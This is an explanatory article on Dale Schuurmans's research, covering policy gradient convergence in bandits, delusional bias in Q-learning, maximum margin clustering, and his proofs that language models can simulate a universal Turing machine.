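# Dale Schuurmans's research on optimization, reinforcement learning and language models as computers

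## Posts in Edmonton and at Google, and the ideas behind the research

Dale Schuurmans is a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada, and a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. He works on machine learning, the study of programs that improve with data or experience. His research covers optimization, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from a score) and, more recently, language models, the systems behind chatbots. Much of his work is theoretical and involves proving what a learning rule or a language model can and cannot do.

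### Career

Schuurmans studied at the University of Alberta before he taught there. The university's directory entry, *Dale Schuurmans, PhD*, lists bachelor's degrees in mathematics (1985) and computing science (1986), a master's in computing science (1988) and a doctorate from the University of Toronto (1996). He then spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow in cognitive science at the University of Pennsylvania and NEC Research. He joined the University of Waterloo in 1998, became an associate professor there in 2002 and moved to Alberta in 2003.

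Schuurmans held a Canada Research Chair in Machine Learning from 2008 to 2018, according to CIFAR's *Dale Schuurmans*. In 2021 CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, appointed him a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. He holds that chair at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton, where he is also a Fellow.

His time at Google is harder to date. He was at Google Brain, then the company's deep learning team, by September 2016, when *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) listed him there with a Google address. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) still gave his affiliation as Google Brain. In April 2023, Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind (Google DeepMind, 2023). *Autoregressive Large Language Models are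 Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024), released in October 2024, gives his affiliation as Google DeepMind.

Schuurmans appears to still be at Google DeepMind, though sources differ on his title. Google's own staff page, Google Research's *Dale Schuurmans*, lists him as Research Director, as does CIFAR. His homepage, the University of Alberta's *Dale Schuurmans*, lists him as a Research Scientist. None of these descriptions is dated. Amii's *Dale Schuurmans* gives an older title, Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google Brain. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, January 2026) lists only Alberta, Amii and CIFAR affiliations, which might suggest that he had left Google. But he spoke that spring at IMSI, a mathematics institute in Chicago, and IMSI's *Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*,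 published in August 2026, describes him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Affiliation lines don't always include every employer, so the later report is probably better evidence.

Edmonton has been a centre of reinforcement learning since Richard Sutton moved there in 2003, the year Schuurmans arrived. Sutton wrote the field's standard textbook with Andrew Barto and later won the Turing Award. In 2017 DeepMind opened its first laboratory outside Britain in the city, under Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. DeepMind announced in January 2023 that it would close the laboratory, where 27 people then worked. Snyder (2023), in *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google's DeepMind*, reported that Sutton was leaving Google but keeping his university post.

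### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. "Cats sleep" might be two tokens, while a rarer word such as "unlearnable" might split into "un", "learn" and "able". Given the tokens $s_1 \dots s_n$, the model assigns a probability $p(s_{n+1} \mid s_1 \dots s_n)$ to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over all other tokens.

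One pass through the model yields only that list of probabilities. To get a longer text, a program picks a token from the list, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the lengthened text. This loop is autoregressive decoding. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities along the way:

$$p(s_{n+1} \dots s_{n+k} \mid s_1 \dots s_n) = p(s_{n+1} \mid s_1 \dots s_n) \cdots p(s_{n+k} \mid s_1 \dots s_{n+k-1}).$$

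The program can pick the next token at random according to the probabilities, or it can use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. Greedy decoding does not necessarily find the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has two possible continuations, each with probability 0.5, and B has one with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text with probability 0.30, although the best text starting with B has probability 0.36.

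Greedy decoding makes a language model deterministic. When the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) is zero and any random seeds are fixed, the same input always produces the same output, so the model is an ordinary function from strings to tokens. Schuurmans and colleagues assume this throughout because they want to compare a language model with classical computing machines, which are also deterministic.

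The context window is the limited stretch of text that a model can take into account at one time. In 2023 Schuurmans gave 4,096 tokens as a typical size. In ordinary decoding, once the text outgrows the window, the earliest tokens drop out. If the window held four tokens and the text were "Ann left her keys at home so", the model would have to choose the next word from "keys at home so" and could not tell whose keys they were.

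### Learning from reward

Decoding uses the model's probabilities as they are. Reinforcement learning is one way to change them, and its terms are easiest to understand through an example that doesn't involve language.

A traveller stands at a fork. The left road gives a reward of 2 and ends. The right road gives no reward at first and leads to a river, where crossing by the bridge gives a reward of 10 and crossing by the ford gives 0. A policy is a rule, often probabilistic, for choosing an action in each situation. For example, a policy might choose left or right with equal probability at the fork, and bridge or ford with equal probability at the river.

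A value function estimates the total future reward expected from a situation or an action. Under the policy just described, going left has a value of 2, going right has a value of 5, and standing at the fork has a value of 3.5. If the traveller always took the bridge, going right would have a value of 10. A value depends on what the learner will do later, so an estimate that assumes the wrong later choices will be misleading even if someone computes it carefully.

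Value-based methods learn such estimates and use them to guide the choice of action. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy itself. Give each road $a$ a score $\theta_a$, and turn the scores into probabilities with the formula $\pi(a) = e^{\theta_a} / \sum_b e^{\theta_b}$. Write $Q(a)$ for the value of road $a$ and $J$ for the expected reward at the fork. If the policy at the river stays as it is, then the slope of $J$ with respect to each score is

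$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,\bigl(Q(a) - J\bigr).$$

A policy gradient step moves each score in proportion to its slope. For the right road the slope is $0.5 \times (5 - 3.5) = 0.75$, and for the left road it is $-0.75$. A step of size 0.1 therefore raises the probability of going right from 50% to about 54%. (In practice the learner does not know $Q$ and has to estimate the slope from the rewards of sampled trips, which makes it noisy.)

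The factor $\pi(a)$ at the front of the formula makes the step small when the policy rarely chooses the action. If the traveller starts with a policy that goes right only 1% of the time, the right road is still better and the step is still in the correct direction. But the same step size now raises the probability from 1% to only about 1.006%. Much of Schuurmans's work on optimization is about whether and how fast such a rule reaches the best policy.

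The same framework applies to language models. The situation is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the model's distribution over tokens. In the usual procedure, as IMSI describes it, a training program samples whole sequences from the model, scores each with a reward function and changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring sequences more probable. The reward might be 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise. In supervised learning, by contrast, the model is given correct pairs of inputs and outputs and learns to reproduce them.

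### Machines that can run any algorithm

Schuurmans's work on language models also draws on the much older theory of computation. He teaches a course at Alberta on formal languages, automata and computability, which centers on the Turing machine. Alan Turing devised the machine in the 1930s to settle whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given mathematical statement is provable.

A Turing machine has a finite set of states, an unlimited tape divided into cells with one symbol in each, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. At each step, the machine looks up its current state $q$ and the symbol $\sigma$ under the head in a fixed table $f(q, \sigma) = (\sigma', m, q')$. It then writes $\sigma'$, moves the head one cell left or right according to $m$, and enters state $q'$. Adding one to a number written as a row of 1s takes two rules. If the head is on a 1, the machine leaves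 it unchanged and moves right; if the head is on a blank, the machine writes a 1 and halts. This turns 111 into 1111, and it works for a row of any length because the tape never runs out.

With a few more rules, the machine can check whether a row of opening brackets is followed by an equal number of closing brackets. It crosses off one opening bracket, moves right to cross off a closing one, and goes back for the next opening bracket. It accepts the string if both kinds run out at the same time.

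Each of these machines does one job, but a universal Turing machine can do the job of any other if its tape holds a description of that machine and its input. A laptop running different programs is a familiar example. Universal machines can be very small. The one in Schuurmans's proofs, $U_{15,2}$, comes from a 2009 paper by Turlough Neary and Damien Woods. It has 15 states and 2 symbols, so its behaviour fits in a table of 30 entries, one of which is the instruction to halt. Under a typical entry, the machine writes 1, moves right and enters state C when it reads 0 in state B. Any system that can apply those 30 entries without error to an unlimited tape can run any algorithm.

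That last step relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure, such as long division on paper. The thesis is not a theorem, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea. The evidence for it is that a Turing machine can compute anything that any other known model of computation can.

No Turing machine, including a universal one, can decide for every program and input whether the program will eventually halt. A universal machine can also be slow, needing a huge number of steps for a simple sum.

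### Why a bounded window falls short

A language model that only reads strings of bounded length is not computationally universal. Schuurmans points out that if such a model is also deterministic, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape.

If the vocabulary has $K$ tokens and the window holds $N$ of them, there are $K^N$ possible full windows. Under greedy decoding, the current window determines the next token, which enters the window as the oldest token drops out. Each window therefore determines the next, so the window acts as the automaton's state, and the number of states is fixed in advance. With two tokens and a window of three, there are eight full windows, so within eight steps the model must either halt or return to an earlier window, after which it repeats itself forever. With 50,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, the number of windows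 has more than 19,000 digits, which is too many for a model to run through in practice but still finite. Random sampling makes the moves between windows random but adds no new windows.

A finite automaton cannot solve the bracket problem for strings of every length. If an automaton with $k$ states reads a row of opening brackets, two different counts between 0 and $k$, $i$ and $j$, must leave it in the same state, because there are $k+1$ possible counts. If $i$ closing brackets then follow each row, the automaton accepts both strings or rejects both, although only the one with $i$ opening brackets balances. Adding states only moves the error to longer strings. The Turing machine avoids the error because it records on its tape which brackets it has matched, and the tape always has more room.

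A laptop also has finite memory, so strictly speaking it too is a finite automaton. That is a good reason not to read the result as a limit on everyday tasks, most of which fit in the window. When a problem needs more memory than the machine has, a laptop can take a larger disk and run the same program, but a model with a fixed window has nowhere to put the extra data. Lewandowski and colleagues accordingly treat an ordinary computer as an example of universal computation within its available resources. The model lacks a place outside the window to keep text and a way of returning to it, and Schuurmans supplies both in his universality proofs.

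In his 2026 talk at IMSI, Schuurmans explained why he thinks the theory of computation is relevant to language models. Classical machine learning fitted a new model to each problem, whereas a language model is a single fixed system that has to handle any problem it is given. Computer scientists have always required this of algorithms, so he argues that the known laws of computation apply to language models too. Some of those laws concern what is possible, and others concern how much work it takes. His research on learning rules makes the same distinction. For example, a policy gradient method may be certain to find the better option eventually but take far too long if it starts with only a 1% chance of choosing it.

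## Optimization and reinforcement learning: when a learning rule finds the best policy

### Maximum margin clustering

Some of Schuurmans's earlier work dealt with problems that have a best answer but no practical way to search for it. One example is clustering, which means sorting unlabelled data into groups. In *Maximum Margin Clustering*, Xu, Neufeld and colleagues (2004) started from the support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes of labelled points. They looked for the labels that would give the widest margin when such a machine was trained on them. Eighty points have $2^{80}$ possible labellings, or about $10^{24}$, which is too many to try.

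Each point $i$ has a label $y_i = \pm 1$. Xu and colleagues replaced the labels with a matrix $M$ whose entries $m_{ij} = y_i y_j$ are 1 if two points share a group and $-1$ if they don't. They minimized the inverse square of the margin, which is convex in $M$ and so has no poor local minima. Linear constraints keep the groups consistent. For example, $m_{ik} \ge m_{ij} + m_{jk} - 1$ puts $i$ and $k$ together whenever both are grouped with $j$. Another constraint limits the difference in group sizes, because putting every point in one group would make the margin unlimited.

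The problem is still hard because every entry must be exactly 1 or $-1$. The relaxation lets entries take any value in between and adds a convex condition, positive semidefiniteness, that every true labelling already meets. Standard software can find the global optimum of the resulting semidefinite program, but this program is not the original problem. An entry might come out as 0.3, and the labels recovered from such a matrix only approximately maximize the margin.

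The approximation did well in small tests. On an artificial data set of joined circles, Xu and colleagues' method misclassified 1% of points, against 24% for spectral clustering and 50% for k-means, two standard methods. On photographs of two people's faces, the error rates were 0%, 16.7% and 24.4%, respectively. The method handled only two groups and needed a boundary through the origin. It also required a lot of computation, since eighty points give a matrix of 6,400 entries and roughly half a million consistency constraints. Zhang, Tsang and Kwok noted in *Maximum margin clustering made practical* that semidefinite programs limited the approach to small data sets, and they avoided using such programs.

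### Policy gradient with exact gradients

The expected reward of a softmax policy is also hard to optimize as a function of the policy's scores, but policy gradient methods try to increase it directly, without any relaxation. Until about 2020, researchers generally assumed that these methods couldn't be guaranteed to reach the best policy. Schuurmans, Jincheng Mei, Csaba Szepesvári and others have since worked out when they do.

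The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which the learner makes one choice and receives a reward. The value $Q(a)$ in the earlier slope formula is then just the mean reward $r(a)$, and the softmax update is

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \eta\,\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a) - J\bigr),$$

where $J$ is again the policy's average reward and $\eta$ is the step size.

Suppose three roads give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy assigns them probabilities of 0.05, 0.94 and 0.01. The average reward is $0.05 + 0.846 + 0.001 = 0.897$. The slope for the best road is $0.05 \times 0.103 = 0.00515$. The slope for the second-best road is also positive, at $0.94 \times 0.003 = 0.00282$, because the worst road lowers the average to just below 0.9. With a step size of 0.4, one update raises the probability of the best road from 5% to about 5.005%.

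Learning nearly stalls here but eventually recovers. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that, with three actions, the best action's probability stops falling once it is large enough relative to the worst action's. For these rewards, it must be at least 4 times as large, and it is already 5 times as large. After roughly 400 to 500 updates, the policy chooses the best road with probability one half.

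Mei and colleagues give a worse example, with the same rewards but a starting policy that puts 94% of the probability on the worst road, 5% on the second-best and 1% on the best. Both good roads then gain probability, but the second-best gains it over four times as fast because the policy takes that road more often. The policy first moves toward the second-best road and needs more than 7,000 steps to leave it. When they swapped the 5% and the 1%, the policy was close to optimal within 100 steps.

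Their main theorem covers any starting point. It assumes that the learner knows the exact slope, rewards lie between 0 and 1, one action is strictly best (a condition they can drop with extra work) and the step size is 2/5. After $t$ updates, the shortfall from the best reward is then at most

$$r(a^*) - J_t \le \frac{5}{c^2\,t},$$

where $c$ is a lower bound on the best action's probability throughout learning. Mei and colleagues proved that $c$ is always above zero. If the policy starts with equal probabilities for $K$ actions, $c$ is at least $1/K$, which for three roads gives a bound of $45/t$. The $1/t$ rate also holds in problems with many situations, provided that training can start from every one of them, although $c$ can then be exponentially small in the number of situations.

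No step size up to 1 gives a faster rate than $1/t$ in the long run. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the best two rewards, the shortfall is eventually at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$. In the three-road example, this is about $0.0017/t$, which is 27,000 times smaller than the upper bound. The bounds therefore establish the $1/t$ rate but give a poor estimate of how many steps a learner needs.

Entropy regularization changes the rate by adding a bonus for keeping the policy random. The learner then maximizes the average of $r(a) - \tau \log \pi(a)$, where $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. Mei and colleagues proved that the error in this problem shrinks exponentially, like $e^{-Ct}$, if the gradient is exact and $\eta$ is at most $1/\tau$. As with the clustering relaxation, the easier problem has a different solution. The new optimum is proportional to $e^{r(a)/\tau}$, so with $\tau = 0.1$ the learner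 quickly approaches a policy that takes the best road only 73% of the time. A smaller $\tau$ brings the optimum closer to the best policy, but it also makes the smallest action probability tiny, and the guaranteed speed depends on that probability. The learner can instead regularize at first and then switch the bonus off. Timing the switch requires the gap $\Delta$, which the learner doesn't know, so Mei and colleagues suggested switching when the policy stops changing much.

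### Learning from samples

When the learner has only sampled rewards, the plain method raises the score of the action $a$ it tried by $\eta(1-\pi(a))R$, where $R$ is the observed reward, and lowers the score of every other action $b$ by $\eta\,\pi(b)R$. On average, this equals the exact update.

Natural policy gradient, a faster method on which the widely used algorithms TRPO and PPO build, adds $\eta\,r(a)$ to each score and converges exponentially when the rewards are known. In the sampled version, the learner adds $\eta R/\pi(a)$ to the score of the action it tried. Suppose the three roads start with equal probabilities, $\eta$ is 1 and the learner tries the 0.9 road first. That road's score rises by 2.7, which takes its probability from 33% to 88%. A second try takes it to 95% and a third to 98%. The chance that the learner never tries another road is the product of these probabilities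 and those for all later tries, about 81%. Since the first pick had a one-in-three chance, about 27% of runs try the second-best road first and never try another.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, proved that sampled natural policy gradient has a positive probability of settling on any given action. They explained this failure with the committal rate, which measures how fast the total probability of the other actions would vanish if the learner tried the same action forever. If it vanishes like $1/t^{\alpha}$, the rate is $\alpha$. A method can be certain to reach the best action only if its rate is at most 1 for every worse action. Natural policy gradient has an infinite rate. Plain policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1, because the factor $1-\pi(a)$ shrinks each increase as the action becomes more likely. This leaves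 enough probability on the other actions that the learner always tries one again. A low rate isn't sufficient, though, because a method that never changes its policy has a rate of 0 but doesn't learn.

Mei and colleagues used this to derive a trade-off between speed and certainty. A method either reaches the best policy with probability 1, at a rate no better than $1/t$, or converges faster but sometimes fails to reach it. The theorem assumes that the best action and at least one worse action have the same committal rate. It also assumes that trying the best action every time makes it at least as probable as any other sequence of trials would, and that rewards are positive and free of noise. They acknowledged that the last condition is a serious idealization.

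The failures are less damaging if the learner can run several times. If one run fails 30% of the time, the chance that four independent runs all fail is less than 1%, and keeping the best run preserves the speed. Mei and colleagues suggested that such failures explain why TRPO and PPO are so sensitive to random seeds. That is plausible, but those algorithms also limit how much each update can change the policy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

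Subtracting a baseline also makes natural policy gradient safe. The learner compares each reward with the policy's average reward $J$ and adds $\eta(R-J)/\pi(a)$ instead. If the policy almost always takes the 0.9 road, $J$ is almost 0.9 and another reward of 0.9 changes very little. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, and the method then converges with probability 1 at a $1/t$ rate, even with noisy rewards. Baselines are usually explained as a way to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, but *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), which Schuurmans co-wrote, proves that the variance in this setting is unbounded with or without the baseline.

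This guarantee has practical limits. The baseline has to be the true average reward, and with noisy rewards the step size also depends on the true mean of the action tried. Convergence can also be very slow. In one simulation with 20 actions, the best action had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95. The policy started with an 88% probability of choosing the second-best action and took about 8 million steps to move away from it.

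### How large a step is safe?

Standard convergence proofs for stochastic gradient methods assume a step size that shrinks over time to control sampling noise. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) showed that the plain method doesn't need this, because the noise fades by itself as the policy approaches a single action. A small constant step size is enough for convergence at a $1/t$ rate. They assumed bounded rewards and no two actions with the same mean reward, and the constant in the rate still depends on the problem and the starting policy. Sharan Vaswani, Michael Lu and Anant Raj later found a mistake in the proof, which a revised version corrects.

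*Small steps no more* (2025), by Schuurmans and co-authors, removed the requirement for a small step. The plain method converges to the best action with probability 1 for any constant step size, again with bounded rewards and no ties. The first part of the argument is short:

- Suppose the learner tries only one action infinitely often. Every other action's score then stays finite.
- The total probability left for the other actions, summed over all steps, is also finite, so the favoured action's score stays finite too.
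- If all scores stay finite, every action keeps at least some fixed probability, so the learner tries each of them infinitely often. This contradicts the assumption.

So at least two actions keep being chosen, and further arguments show that the method settles on the best action. The 2021 warning about locking onto a wrong action still applies to sampled natural policy gradient without a suitable baseline, but not to the plain method, whatever its constant step size.

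A policy that eventually converges to the best action can still lose a lot of reward along the way. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action, and a good bandit method keeps it growing only logarithmically. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, cites a 2025 result that logarithmic regret requires a step size no larger than the gap between the best two actions, and can fail with a larger one. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds that, in a continuous-time model, any fixed step size gives convergence if there are no ties, but the logarithmic regret bound needs a small one. A method can converge and still miss that bound because a few runs that spend a very long time on the wrong action can dominate the average loss.

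In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore bounded the regret of the ordinary step-by-step method. The step size $\eta$ must be of order $\Delta_{\min}^2/(\Delta_{\max}\log n)$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest gaps from the best reward and $n$ is the number of choices made. For the three roads and a million choices, this is about 0.0008, up to a constant factor. The bound is proportional to $\log n/\eta$, and because $\eta$ must shrink like $1/\log n$, the bound grows like $(\log n)^2$, somewhat faster than logarithmically. Lattimore called the step-size requirement "disappointing". It seems to be the main practical limit on the optimistic results, because without knowing the gaps, one can't tell which step sizes are small enough.

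### Delusional bias

In all these bandit results, each action has its own score. In larger problems, the learner must share parameters between situations, which rules out some combinations of actions. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, showed that this causes a distinct error, called delusional bias, in Q-learning, a standard value-based method. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the highest estimated value available in the next situation. Delusional bias arises when no available policy can make all the choices that those estimates assume.

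An example with two situations, A and B, shows this. Going forward from A leads to B, and going forward from B gives a reward of 2. Stopping gives 0 in both. The learner has one adjustable weight $w$ and values going forward at $0.8w$ in A and $-w$ in B. It therefore goes forward in A only if $w$ is positive and in B only if $w$ is negative, so no value of $w$ makes it go forward in both.

Q-learning does not account for this conflict. At B, the reward of 2 moves $w$ toward $-2$. At A, the update uses B's high value as its target and moves $w$ back up, even though the learner would stop at B if $w$ were positive. If the two updates are equally frequent, $w$ settles at about $-0.82$. The learner then values going forward from B at 0.82 when the correct value is 2, and would wrongly prefer an alternative worth 1. Without the update at A, $w$ would reach $-2$ and the value at B would be correct.

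In Lu and colleagues' full example, which has four situations, the best policy the learner can represent earns 0.5, but Q-learning settles on one that earns 0.3. They also found that delusional bias can make the estimates diverge. A larger network doesn't remove the problem in principle, because any network of fixed size has some combination of choices it can't express.

Their remedy, a policy-consistent update, stores several values for each action, each with the set of parameters for which it holds. In the example, going forward from A is worth 2 if $w$ is negative and 0 otherwise. But going forward from A requires a positive $w$, so the algorithm deletes the 2. Lu and colleagues proved that this procedure finds the best policy in the available class. The proof assumes a table of values for each situation and action, and a subroutine that checks whether any parameters produce a given set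 of choices.

They tested it on a 4×4 grid with four random features per action. Ordinary methods produced policies with zero value in 9 of 10 trials, while the consistent version came close to the global optimum.

The algorithm's drawback is the amount of computation it can need. With $n$ situations, $m$ actions and a policy class of VC dimension $d$ (a measure of how many independent choices it can express), the bound on the work per iteration includes the factor $\left[\binom{m}{2}n\right]^{2d}$. For the small grid this is $96^8$, or about $7 \times 10^{15}$. Actual runs need far fewer sets, but the bound grows quickly with $d$. The consistency check is easy for linear models but NP-hard for deep networks, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A reviewer quoted in NIPS's *Non-delusional Q-learning and value-iteration* (2018) thought the algorithm too complex for immediate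 use on interesting problems. In *ConQUR*, Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) developed a version for deep networks that needs less computation. It penalizes inconsistent value estimates and tracks several candidate networks at once. This reduces the bias but is not guaranteed to remove it.

### Work from 2025

Lu and colleagues had also warned that a policy can be poor even when the error in the value estimates is small. In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ayoub, Szepesvári, Schuurmans and colleagues studied which measure of error is most useful for choosing actions. They proved that mean absolute error is better than the usual mean squared error for controlling how far the learned policy falls short of the best one.

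Two sets of estimates can have the same mean squared error but different mean absolute errors. If one set is wrong by 0.1 everywhere, and the other is wrong by 1 in 1% of cases and otherwise exact, both have a mean squared error of 0.01. The mean absolute error is 0.1 for the first set and 0.01 for the second, and the first can mislead the learner in every close decision. Ayoub and colleagues found that cross-entropy losses, which are common in classification, fit mean absolute error better than squared loss does. In experiments with linear models, algorithms that used cross-entropy losses could outperform those trained on squared loss.

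Even with a better loss, the learner can only choose from a limited set of policies. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) studies the general case of an agent that is smaller than the world it learns from and runs as a computation inside it. The hypothesis comes from Javed and Sutton, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to summarize the view that nobody can fully simulate the real world.

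*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a reason why more memory would not be enough. An agent that is part of its world would have to model itself in every detail, and that model would be as big as the agent. If so, the agent may be unable to represent the best policy, and may do better to keep adapting than to settle on a single policy. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which is that larger models tend toward the same representation of reality. If they are right, an agent trained on enough simulated problems might need little further learning in the real world.

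## Proofs that language models can carry out any computation

Schuurmans has published three proofs, two of them with co-authors, that a language model can carry out computations too large to fit in its context window. In each proof, a model exactly simulates the small universal machine $U_{15,2}$, which can run any algorithm. The 2023 proof gives the model an external memory, while the 2024 and 2026 proofs use only the text that the model reads and writes.

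### 2023: a model with an external memory

In the first proof, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, acts as the processor. The memory is a dictionary that stores a piece of text under each name. A short Python program connects the two and repeats this loop:

1. Fetch the prompt stored under the name `op`, and stop if it is the word "halt".
2. Replace the placeholders in the prompt with values from memory.
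3. Send the prompt to the model.
4. Search the reply for assignments, such as `x="1"`, and store the new values.

Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each of the machine's 15 states. The tape cells are numbered entries in the memory, and an entry called `i` holds the position of the head. For example, if the machine is in state A and its head is on cell 42, which contains a 0, it should write 0, move right and enter state B.

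The prompt for state A begins with worked examples of the notation. It then gives a default result and another that applies only if the symbol is 1. The program inserts the 0 from cell 42, so the condition becomes `if 0==1`, which is false. The correct reply is therefore the default, `op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1`. The program then stores the prompt for state B under `op`, writes 0 in cell 42 and raises `i` to 43.

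The model's input depends only on the state and the symbol under the head, not on the cell number or the rest of the tape, so there are at most 30 different prompts, however long the computation runs. State F does the same thing for both symbols, so it needs only one prompt, which leaves 29. Schuurmans ran all 29 at temperature zero, and the model answered each correctly. If the memory matches the machine's tape and state before a step, a correct reply ensures that it still matches after the step. By induction, the simulation is exact for any number of steps.

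Schuurmans reported that, in getting those 29 answers, he found the model's behaviour brittle, that some other large models failed, and that the prompts had to be very terse. He had the most trouble with conditionals. He couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if X then Y, else Z", so each prompt has a default and one exception. A universal machine with 6 states and 4 symbols would have needed three conditionals per state, and he could make that machine work only by adding states. The proof therefore relies on a small, carefully chosen part of the model's behaviour and isn't evidence that the model was good at following programs in general.

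The Python program also finds the right cell, moves the head and loads the next prompt, while the model only chooses between two results given in its prompt. Schuurmans had limited the program to operations that a finite automaton can perform, such as matching patterns, so that it could not be universal on its own. But in 2024 Schuurmans and colleagues conceded that the program's parsers "offload computational responsibility from the language model".

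### 2024: text as the memory

Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini removed the memory and the parsers. In their version, the model reads a long string from its start, two symbols at a time, and a program adds the model's output to the end. They call this loop extended autoregressive decoding when the model can write more than one symbol per step.

The loop works like a Lag system, a type of rule system that Wang introduced in 1963. At each step, a Lag system matches the first symbols of a string to a rule, appends the rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol. The string therefore acts as a queue, in which symbols added at the end eventually reach the front.

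To simulate a Turing machine, the system has to move the head in both directions along this queue. Mark the head's position with a star. Three kinds of rule move it left:

- If neither of the first two symbols has a star, append the first one unchanged.
- If the second symbol has the star, append the first one with a star.
- If the first symbol has the star, append it without the star.

Starting from a b c\* d, these rules give

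$$a\,b\,c^*\,d \;\to\; b\,c^*\,d\,a \;\to\; c^*\,d\,a\,b^* \;\to\; d\,a\,b^*\,c.$$

If the string is read as a ring, the order of the letters hasn't changed, and the star has moved from c to its left neighbour b.

Moving the star right is much harder. At each step the system reads two neighbouring symbols but rewrites only the left one, so information can only travel left. To reach the symbol on its right, the star has to go almost all the way round the ring and stop at the right place. Schuurmans and colleagues solved this with three markers. One stays at the starting position, a fast one circles the ring, and a slow one moves one place left each time the fast one reaches it. When the slow marker arrives just to the right of the fixed one, a last signal goes round the ring and turns the slow marker into the new head position. In a string of $n$ symbols, a left move takes $n-1$ steps and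 a right move takes $n(n-1)^2+n+1$.

The number of symbols the model can write per step determines what the system can compute. If it can write only one, each step deletes one symbol and adds another, so the string never changes length. Such a system is no more powerful than a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine that can't leave the cells its input occupies. It can solve the bracket problem for strings of any length, because it can cross off brackets in the input itself, but some computations need more space than their input takes up.

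Letting a rule output two symbols removes the fixed limit on memory. When the head reaches the marker at the end of the string, a rule writes a blank cell followed by a new end marker, so the string grows by one cell. The system can then simulate any Turing machine.

For $U_{15,2}$, the construction gives 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and only 16 of the rules write two symbols. Each symbol combines a tape symbol, a machine state or blank, and a marker or blank. Schuurmans and colleagues encoded every symbol as a pair of tokens and gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a single system prompt, a fixed text that comes before every input. When they tested the model on the left-hand side of each rule, it gave the correct output in all 2,027 cases under greedy decoding.

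### 2026: an open model and untrained networks

Checking this kind of proof requires access to the same model. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans had repeated the test on a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but that model was then deprecated, so outsiders could no longer verify the result. They switched to Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Their version of the Lag system uses 249 symbols and has 1,857 rules, 14 of which write two symbols. An automated search revised the system prompt, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback, until the model reproduced all 1,857.

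Lewandowski and colleagues also tested networks with random weights that had never been trained on text. The 2024 paper ended with an "admittedly extreme" conjecture that a randomly initialized language model is almost certain to be a universal computer.

An untrained network can't follow written instructions, so they instead looked for a codebook that assigns a code to each of the 249 symbols. Given the codes for two symbols, the network must output the code for whatever the matching rule produces. They trained an encoder and a decoder to find suitable codes and left the network itself frozen.

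They tried three architectures:

- attention networks, the type behind most current language models
- recurrent networks, which update an internal state as they read each symbol
- meta networks, which adjust a small linear network by gradient descent as they read.

Each architecture was trained from 30 random initializations. Every run succeeded when the networks used vectors of 64 numbers, some after about 1,000 training iterations. This is good evidence that success is common, but it doesn't prove the conjecture. Thirty successes in 30 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10% for each architecture.

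Lewandowski and colleagues concluded that a language model has its computational power even without training. Training increases its programmability, meaning how easily someone can find a prompt that makes the model perform a desired computation. People can instruct a trained model in English but must use a specially constructed code for an untrained one. Schuurmans made a similar point in his 2025 talk *Language Models and Computation*, arguing that combining informal language with formal computation offers new ways to elicit computations without changing what is computable.

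### How much of the work does the model do?

One reason for doubt is that the system prompt contains copies of the entire rule table. The model only has to look up the right entry and copy the output, without working out what a Turing machine would do next. Even so, the search for a working prompt shows that doing this without a single mistake is harder than it sounds.

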